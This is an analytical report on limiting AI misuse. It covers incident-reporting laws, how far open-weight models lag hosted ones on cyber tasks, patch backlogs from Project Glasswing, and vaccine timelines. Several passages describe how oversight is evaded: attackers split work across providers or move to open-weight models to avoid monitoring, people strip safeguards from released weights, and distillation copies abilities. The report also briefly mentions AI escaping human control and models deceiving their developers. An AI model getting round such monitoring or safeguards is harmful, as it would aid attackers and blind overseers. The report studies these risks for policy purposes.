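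Screening by suppliers doesn't depend on understanding the AI. It also examines different evidence from a misuse classifier, which reads a conversation, so their failures may be close to independent. If they are, and a classifier misses 10% of dangerous projects while screening misses 3%, both would miss about 0.3%. However, real projects may be harder to recognise than the test sequences, and screening protects only against people whose suppliers do it. A list of known threats is also of little use against a toxin that resembles nothing on it. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting the danger of new proteins people might create is a further challenge.

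### Duties to report incidents

Until recently, a company that discovered a serious incident could largely decide whether to tell anyone. The EU's AI Act now requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines for these reports. California and New York have passed their own laws.

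| Rule | In effect | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Since August 2025; enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
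| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | 72 hours |

These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident or of its model's part in it, so an incident that nobody notices never triggers one. They can shorten the delay between discovery and disclosure, but not the delay before discovery, which lasted about seven months in one of OpenAI's incidents.

How a law defines a reportable incident matters as much as its reporting deadline. California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. An espionage campaign like GTG-1002, which as far as anyone knows injured nobody, would probably not qualify, even though it showed other developers what to look for. A law that requires reports only after severe harm will miss many smaller incidents that could help people prevent such harm.

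### Privacy, divided plans and private computers

Stored records that can reveal a slow campaign also contain other people's medical questions, legal problems and business plans. Some business customers therefore insist that the developer store nothing, and the platform behind the chikungunya request used such an arrangement. Eslamimehr suggests keeping few ordinary records, encrypting sensitive evidence, deleting it after a fixed time and dividing access to it among several people. This would reduce the harm from a leak or a prying employee, but investigators couldn't reconstruct a campaign from deleted records.

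Even complete records may not reveal a plan if each part of it is ordinary. Anthropic found a buyer in Russia who was using Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are routine requests for a purchasing manager. In another case, an app company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

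Attackers can also divide their work among several companies' models, so that no developer can see all of it. The dating-app company used different developers' models for different jobs. Anthropic passed its findings to the other developers, but only after it uncovered the scheme. To detect such a plan early, companies would have to compare records about customers they only suspect, which would worsen the privacy problem.

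This monitoring does not cover open-weight models run on private computers. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that most groups behind cyber threats would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have since been retraining open models for their own intelligence work.

If half of the 100 dangerous users in the earlier example switched to such models, the same three stages of review would identify about 45 of the 100 instead of 89. The real loss could be worse, because the people who try hardest to avoid detection have the strongest reason to switch. Only a later barrier, such as a DNA company's screening or the victim's own defences, could then stop their plans.

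## How fast restricted capabilities spread

Restricting a dangerous model protects people only until someone can get the same abilities elsewhere. By mid-2026, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best hosted models in cyber abilities.

### Opposite trends in cost

A government that wants to limit powerful AI could target either the most capable models of the day, whatever they can do, or one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Toner calls these frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching an ability someone else has already achieved gets cheaper.

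As a hypothetical example, suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to develop at first, and the cost falls by 70% a year. It would cost $2.7 million after three years and about $240,000 after five. A government would need to watch a handful of companies at first but thousands later, so a restriction that worked well in the first year could fail by the fifth.

Toner writes that an AI system that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Nuclear technology has not developed this way. In her comparison, if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year, inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

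Misuse mostly requires a fixed level of capability. Someone who wants to disable a hospital's computers needs a model good enough to do it, which may be far from the best, and they need a better one only if the hospital improves its defences.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer, the time people have to prepare for a dangerous ability, has two parts. If f is the number of months of warning before any model has the ability, and d is the number of months it then takes to spread,

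buffer = f + d.

Better forecasts increase f, and delays to open releases increase d. If evaluators recognise an ability only when a model demonstrates it, f is zero. If they predict it six months earlier, a four-month lag leaves ten months to prepare. A month of warning is worth as much as a month of delay in the formula, but it may be worth less in practice because people are reluctant to spend money on a danger that no model has demonstrated.

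Toner thought this warning had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. But the trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign that later models, from mid-2025, gave beginners an advantage in the laboratory. Her warning may still have been useful, because a buffer is supposed to begin before the danger arrives, though officials may stop listening if such warnings keep coming early.

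The buffer could also vanish if, as Toner mentions, somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Nobody would need to release a new model, so d would be close to zero. She is also less hopeful that adaptation will work against AI that escapes human control. People have often adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves.

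### How far behind open-weight models are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. Since January 2026, open-weight models have matched each score an average of four months after a hosted model first reached it. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, about five months after Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5. The lag was longer if another hosted model had passed Kimi K2.6's score before Gemini 3 Pro did. But the scores are uncertain (148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro), so a lag estimated from a single comparison could be wrong by months.

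The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and about ten runs at The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

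The institute also tested V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best hosted model for cyber work. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
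|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which shows no sign that the general lag is shrinking. The cyber lag appears to have shrunk in the British figures, though the later figure is based on two models. The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities, such as biology, from its cyber tests. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated their lag.

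Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match it between August and November 2026. But the institute says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview made six months of ordinary progress in a single release, and open-weight developers kept to their ordinary pace, they would need about six months longer and would match it between February and May 2027.

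### Whether an open-weight model has caught up with Mythos Preview

The security writer Tom Uren was premature in arguing, in June 2026, that advances in open-weight models of GLM-5.2's generation had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot (Uren, 2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber work than the strongest hosted American models. SC Media quotes Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep, whose own tests of GLM-5.2 had impressed him, as saying that open-weight models had not yet caught up with Mythos' most consequential capabilities.

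Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took the lead among open-weight models in July. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at offensive tasks in a joint evaluation by the British and American institutes. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps in April, on what appears to be the same simulation.

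The next candidate was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, whose weights became public on 28 August, inside the August-to-November window. The table shows Z.ai's published results, as reported in Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
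| ExploitBench (building attacks on flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws on CyberGym, although that benchmark may no longer be hard enough to separate the best models. It is well behind at exploiting flaws but improving quickly. It scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench than a model about two months older, and another gain of that size would take it past Mythos 5.

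Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October, gives an outside estimate of the lag. It uses an index of about fifteen cyber tests, most of which, according to Epoch AI, measure how well a model can construct exploits. On this index, GLM-5.3 matched the best hosted models from six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the count starts in mid-October instead, the date falls between mid-March and mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The earlier dates are more likely because a lag is normally measured from one release to another, and they also fit GLM-5.3's weaker results at exploitation.

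On the public evidence up to October, an open-weight model had matched the Mythos class at finding known flaws but probably not at exploiting them. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, but criminals could still do serious damage that way.

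### Rivals, copying, theft and falling costs

Another developer can reach the same ability independently. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the British institute took its results as a sign that recent gains in cyber ability were not limited to one family of models. By July, according to SC Media, GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. OpenAI hosts both of its models, so it can still monitor their users and withdraw the models. But an attacker can choose whichever developer has the weakest safeguards.

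A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic has caught at least one attempt to do this to its strongest models, but that doesn't show how much time copying saves. The headline of The Decoder's article on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind at exploitation. Distillation might have this effect because a copier can't learn from answers the original model refuses to give. If so, trusted access and misuse classifiers slow copying as well as direct misuse.

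Theft of a model's weights could eliminate the lag. The outsiders who reportedly used Mythos Preview did not have its weights, so their access is little evidence of how likely such a theft is. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice, so the likelihood of theft is much harder to estimate than the lag of models that companies release openly.

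The cost of using a capability keeps falling after it becomes openly available. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts help if success depends partly on luck, but not if the model can't complete a necessary step.

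Hardware remains an obstacle for individuals. Cornelißen says running GLM-5.3 requires at least 217 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. But a criminal group can rent the hardware, or one person can run a model for many customers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that is still true, an ability that first appeared in April 2026 could reach home computers by the spring of 2027.

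### Whether to stop the spread or prepare for it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep AI that could enable a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely. Under their nonproliferation strategy, as Toner describes it, governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect the weights of dangerous models from theft, and technical safeguards would make models less likely to help with attacks.

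Toner objects only to using these measures to hold back a fixed capability for more than a couple of years. Export controls can limit how many organisations can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from putting eight graphics processors in a basement. As the necessary hardware shrinks, a government still enforcing the ban would have to watch more and more people and would catch a smaller share of violators. She therefore expects such a regime to be ineffective and to damage freedom.

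Toner supports delaying open releases by months or years, and she has found that many people who call for nonproliferation want little more than that when pressed. The remaining disagreement is about what happens if society can't adapt in time. If a country needed three years to secure its power grid but had a seven-month buffer, doubling the buffer would not be enough. Someone who expects this will find permanent restrictions more attractive, even intrusive ones. Toner accepts that adaptation may fail in such cases, but she doesn't think a ban would last long enough either.

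### How much danger an open-weight model adds

Defenders of open models can point to considerable benefits, many of which the British institute also recognises. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. A company can adapt the model to its work and rely on it, since nobody can remotely withdraw or change it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

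Openness can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

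Defenders also ask how much danger a new open-weight model adds to what attackers already have. OpenAI asked this about gpt-oss. It trained a copy of the model to carry out malicious tasks, found that the copy was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025.

Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable, but the standard loosens with each release, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. If each release may be 10% more dangerous than the last, ten releases make the available models about 2.6 times as dangerous, although every one of them passed. The result also depends on which models are used for comparison. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both hosted and open models. The developer of a hosted model can block requests and close accounts, so an attacker gains something from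 an open-weight model even if it is no more capable than a hosted one.

A pilot study in July 2026 gives some idea of how much AI models help with terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for such help from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four hosted. About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. In 15% of cases the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it anyway.

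The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so openness alone did not explain which models did badly. But two other open-weight models in the sample, which people had altered to remove their safeguards, complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A developer can therefore make an open-weight model refuse about as well as a hosted one, but can't ensure that it still refuses after someone has altered it.

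The pilot had only four hosted models and two altered ones, so its percentages are rough. Each request was a single question, and a user who kept asking might have got more. But an answer that a grader rates highly may not help anyone carry out an attack, as the laboratory trial with novices showed. Removing safeguards can also make a model less capable.

### Safeguards that survive release

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't rely on monitoring or closing accounts, so protections have to be built into the model or applied before release. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reviews the options and concludes that none offers a hard guarantee. AISI's researchers have the most confidence in filtering the training data and in full-access audits, where testers may alter the model to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did this kind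 of testing on gpt-oss, but carried it out itself.

Filtering means removing dangerous material, such as texts useful for making biological weapons, from the data before a model is trained on it. A model can instead be trained to refuse questions it could otherwise answer, but others can undo that training quickly and cheaply. Teaching a model knowledge it never had is much harder. In experiments, the institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as safeguards added after training, without a significant loss of performance on other tasks.

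Filtering training text probably works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out specialised papers on viruses and still have a good programming assistant, but much of the knowledge needed to repair software also helps in breaking it. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3's cyber abilities emerged during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, and that they developed faster than expected. Filtering the original text might not have prevented that.

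Z.ai also tried staged access before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and said it would delay the public release for about two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, according to KrASIA. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners could use the model during the delay, in controlled environments. Z.ai published the weights two weeks after the announcement.

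Two weeks adds little to a buffer of four to seven months, but it gives the partners a head start and lets the developer find problems while it can still decide not to publish. Z.ai also planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, but a developer can't enforce such a limit on copies that people run themselves. Özcan and colleagues suggest that only verified users should ever get the weights of some advanced models. That would be safer than publishing them, but a single leak would make the weights public for good.

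Developers don't have to take any of these precautions just because another developer did. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks so far does not cover open models.

### What image and video generators show about release choices

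Sexual deepfakes provide a longer record of what happens when companies release similar technology in different ways. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper et al., 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. In April, OpenAI released DALL-E 2 as a hosted model. It had filtered the training data, and it checked requests and images and suspended suspicious users. The study found no evidence that people had used DALL-E 2 on any scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. In August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, which it had trained on poorly filtered data. Users could easily switch off the content filter released with it. Models derived from Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making sexual images of people without their consent.

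OpenAI's caution with its own model delayed this abuse by at most about four months. The abuse began in earnest when another company released a comparable model without effective safeguards.

The study then counted how often each of ten popular families of open-weight video generators came up in online communities for sexual content and in communities that exclude it. On Reddit, two families, Wan 2.x and Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for 86% of the search results in the sexual communities and 40% in the others. Mochi 1 accounted for 0.2% of results in the sexual communities and 4% in the others. Misuse was therefore concentrated in a few models, and their general popularity did not fully explain this.

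The pattern was weaker on Civitai, a site for sharing models and the videos people make with them. Wan 2.x produced 94% of the sexual videos there but also 91% of the others, so its share of the sexual videos mostly reflects its popularity. The counts also include sexual content of every kind, because the researchers could not count non-consensual videos separately. And people may misuse a model because it makes better videos, not because its developer was careless. The study supports the claim that developers' choices affect misuse, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

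Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can get round them. This is clearly true of deepfakes, where each prevented case spares a victim. It can also be true of catastrophes. In the earlier example, a thousand independent attempts had a 63% chance of at least one success. If obstacles discourage 900 of the attackers, that chance falls to about 10%. But the people who give up will mostly be the least skilled and least determined, so the real reduction would be smaller.

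## Whether defences can be built before a capability spreads

Delaying a dangerous capability prevents harm only if defenders use the delay, and only if they finish before attackers get the capability. If D is the time defenders need and B is the time they have, the condition is

D < B.

For cyber attacks, the time available to build defences (B) is roughly the four to seven months before an open-weight model catches up, plus any earlier warning. The time needed to build them (D) is made up of several steps, and AI shortens some of these much more than others.

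### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

| Step | Realistic time for one serious flaw | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Hours to days with a frontier model | Very little, once somebody looks |
| Verify it | Days to weeks | Few people can reproduce a flaw and judge how serious it is |
| Disclose it to whoever maintains the software | Days to weeks | Maintainers already have a pile of other reports |
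| Write the patch (the repair) | About two weeks | Maintainers may be volunteers, and a repair needs testing |
| Install it everywhere | Often more than a month | Owners must test it, interrupt their services and find every affected machine |

The two-week figure for writing a patch is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. The installation figure comes from the Hindustan Times editorial *Lessons on security from Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan outages*. The other times are rough estimates. All the times add up to two or three months, so defenders can repair a single flaw well within the buffer.

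Defenders have thousands of flaws to repair. When reports arrive faster than people can deal with them, the last flaw in the queue waits for all the others, so the wait, D, is roughly the backlog divided by the number of repairs per month. A model that finds flaws ten times faster doesn't shorten that wait, and lengthens it if the number of people writing patches stays the same.

### What Project Glasswing found and what got repaired

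Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, is the best test so far of whether defences can be built before a capability spreads. Partners found at least 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and Anthropic used the model to look for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic gave figures for each step of the open-source work in an update on 22 May 2026.

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical | Number |
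|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the reviewing, and Anthropic did the rest. The model was usually right that a flaw existed but often exaggerated how serious it was. If the unreviewed flaws are like the reviewed ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. That estimate may be too high if the reviewers began with the most convincing reports.

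Only 75 of the disclosed flaws, or 14%, had patches. Anthropic had yet to disclose another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Even if all 75 patches came in the 45 days after Anthropic announced the project, fixing 3,900 flaws at that rate would take more than six years.

That projection is too pessimistic, because patches are always scarce at the start. Anthropic expected many more within the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw. It also thought it had missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But it conceded that the low number reflected "a genuine problem", because its reports were adding work for maintainers who already had too much.

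Organisations that repair their own code did far better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product based on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Those flaws were of every severity, so the comparison with the 75 is loose. Still, a company with paid programmers and authority over its own code can move much faster than a volunteer responding to a stranger's report.

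Anthropic gave no newer count of patches when it announced the project's successor in October, but Microsoft, one of the original partners, has published later figures that suggest what a large company can do. It patched 1,413 flaws in October and 1,093 in November (Selden, 2026, *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*), compared with about 170 in October 2025 (Entrepreneur, *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*). Nobody outside Microsoft knows how many of these flaws Mythos found. Even so, the eightfold increase in a year shows that Microsoft has removed much of the delay in writing patches, though its customers still have to install them.

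### Schneier's objection

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move". He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches, thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws.

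Anthropic's two-week average may cover only finished repairs, which would help explain the low number of patches. If serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, most of those disclosed before early May should have had patches by 22 May. But an average over finished repairs leaves out slow ones that are still under way. If Anthropic's figure was calculated this way, the true average is longer and the two weeks in the table above is too optimistic.

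Schneier's case against secrecy would be stronger now than it was in June. Publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, so the custom is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch. Every flaw Anthropic had disclosed to maintainers by May passed those limits before December. The custom no longer justifies keeping those flaws secret, and outsiders should be able to check Anthropic's totals against a list.

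His claim about rival models is harder to accept as stated. His post contains no test results, and one of his readers replied that nobody could make the claim without the data he was complaining about. Mythos Preview led the UK AI Security Institute's tests in April, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close, but those tests measured how well models attack practice networks, not how well they find flaws in real programs. Anthropic's own evidence on finding flaws is that Mozilla found over ten times as many with Mythos Preview as with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, not a rival's.

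Schneier was right that outsiders could not verify the project's results, but he didn't show that other models would have done as well. If they would have, the case for urgency is stronger, because attackers could have used those models too.

### Why a patch can help attackers

Once a patch is public, attackers can work out the flaw from it, as the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and then attack anyone who has not installed it. In November, Google reported an AI system that does this without human involvement, according to the Hindustan Times. Defenders may therefore have much less time to install a published patch than the months they have before an open-weight model catches up.

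Estimates of that time differ widely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*, reports three of them:

- The security firm VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.
- The security firm CrowdStrike found that when attackers used publicly available demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation came within 48 hours of the code's release.
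- The cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth put the average at minus seven days, meaning that attackers typically strike a week before a repair exists.

A company that takes five weeks to install a patch is faster than the 80-day median, but too slow to stop an attacker who strikes within 48 hours. If Perlroth is right, faster installation wouldn't help against the typical attack. But her figure can't describe flaws in general, because attackers were already exploiting only one of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft patched in November, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026).

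Attackers exploit only a small share of software flaws. *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Josh Bressers counted 100,000 published flaws in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about one in 73. Defenders can partly predict which flaws attackers will choose, so they can patch those quickly and take longer over the rest. Lichtenberg cites a recount in which the number of flaws flagged for urgent repair had not grown much even though the total had more than doubled.

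Some machines will never be repaired. Since October, hackers have overheated refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets by logging in to controllers that were open to the internet. The manufacturer told reporters that most of the French units no longer receive security updates. D has no upper limit for a flaw in such a device unless the owner replaces or disconnects the device.

### The system failures of November 2026

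The November outages at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration were two of four failures of major American systems within six days. Perlroth wrote of a "vulnpocalypse", in which AI finds flaws faster than software makers can fix them. The table gives the explanations officials and companies have offered for the failures.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
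| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A defect from a July update, which appeared only under heavier load | None, according to Microsoft |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network | Telecommunications maintenance that overwhelmed old routers with traffic | None shown |
| 16 November | Chase and other large banks | In Chase's case, a software bug in its own hardware | None shown |
| 17 November | The internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Urgent patching, according to the Director of National Intelligence | Indirect: AI helped find the flaws |

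No company or agency has called any of these failures an attack. According to NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week*, Perlroth herself wrote that what she was hearing didn't contradict the view that most of them were "the result of screwy updates".

Fortune also ran an unsupported headline saying that bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". The story beneath it, Lichtenberg (2026), *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, covered a television interview in which the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said somebody in the technology industry had told him AI might be behind that Monday's failures at several banks and at United Airlines. He meant AI tools that change code and disrupt older systems. He was "98 percent" certain that there had been no cyberattack, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos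 Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*. Mullin's theory is also unsupported for now.

Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) points out that the NSA's failure is the only one with a public link to AI. AI had helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. On 21 October the NSA and two other agencies told organisations to install the fixes immediately or take their systems offline. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* quotes the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, as saying that the patching had stopped some systems from restarting properly. The NSA's statement mentioned only routine maintenance.

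If Clayton is right, one of the world's most capable security agencies was still repairing its own network 27 days after telling everyone else to repair theirs immediately. CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* (2026) reports that the disruption kept many employees at home for three days. Staff used backup channels, and some old systems were unaffected because the agency keeps them separate from the rest.

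Defenders can therefore hurt themselves by trying to shorten D. Suppose one repair in 10,000 breaks something important, independently of the others. An organisation that installs 170 repairs a month then has a 1.7% chance of a serious failure each month, and one that installs 1,400 has a 13% chance. Testing each repair lowers the risk but takes time, during which attackers can use the flaw. According to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026), the chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING told Bloomberg TV that the bank shuts systems down at the first sign of trouble because it considers a break-in worse than a few hours without a service.

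Real attacks were increasing at the same time. Reuters' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, most of which saw sharp rises in October, many between 30% and 100%. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7, whose count rose by 41%, saw no increase in severe incidents.

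India's cyber security agency warned in November of a campaign that used AI tools to make unauthorised transfers from Indian lenders. IANS's *CERT-In Warns Banks, NBFCs, Fintechs As AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' Cyberattacks Escalate* (2026) reports that in several cases the attackers returned to organisations that had not fully repaired the weaknesses after an earlier warning, even though they had weeks to do so.

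### From an outbreak to a vaccine

In biology, the corresponding steps are detecting an outbreak and then designing, testing, manufacturing and distributing a countermeasure. COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed for a new disease, show how long each step can take.

| Step | How long it took for COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Detect the outbreak | About four weeks, from the first known patients in early December 2019 to China's report to the World Health Organization on 31 December |
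| Design a vaccine | A few days: scientists published the virus's genetic sequence around 10 January 2020, and the US company Moderna had its design by 13 January |
| Test it | About eleven months, including two to prepare for the first human trial in March, until US authorisation in December |
| Manufacture and distribute it | Most of another year before half the world's people had received a first dose of any vaccine |

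The whole process took nearly two years, but design took less than a week. AI is likely to help most with design, where there was almost no time left to save. It may also help researchers choose better candidates and plan trials, but volunteers still need weeks to respond to a vaccine, and factories still have to fill the vials.

The G7 governments have endorsed a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a huge improvement, but a disease could still spread widely in that time. If 100 people are infected at first and the number doubles every week, it reaches about 1.6 million after 14 weeks. If masks and isolation slow the doubling to once a fortnight, it reaches 12,800. Simple measures that slow the spread can therefore help more than a somewhat faster vaccine.

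Nobody can finish a vaccine against an unknown pathogen before the outbreak, so defenders have to use the buffer for measures that work against many pathogens. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine and factories that can quickly expand production. She stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch. The measures differ greatly in how long they take. A government can buy masks within months, but researchers have been trying to make a universal flu vaccine for decades.

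### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

In a study published in 2025 of how much AI might add to the risk of an epidemic, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. It asked them about a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. These are the median expert's estimates, with the ten-year risks they would imply if nothing changed.

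| Situation | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI capability | 0.3% | 3% |
| With an AI model that matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% | 14% |
| With that model, plus safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

By these estimates, the capability multiplies the risk by five, and the two precautions remove about 90% of the increase. This supports the view that people can prevent most of the added risk.

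But the figures are opinions that can't be checked against a record, because nobody has seen an AI-enabled epidemic. Being good at forecasting elections doesn't ensure that somebody can tell a yearly risk of 0.3% from one of 0.03%. The ratio between the estimates is probably more reliable than the estimates themselves, since a person who is too pessimistic about epidemics will tend to be too pessimistic in all three rows. The ratio could still be wrong if the experts share a mistaken idea of what holds terrorists back.

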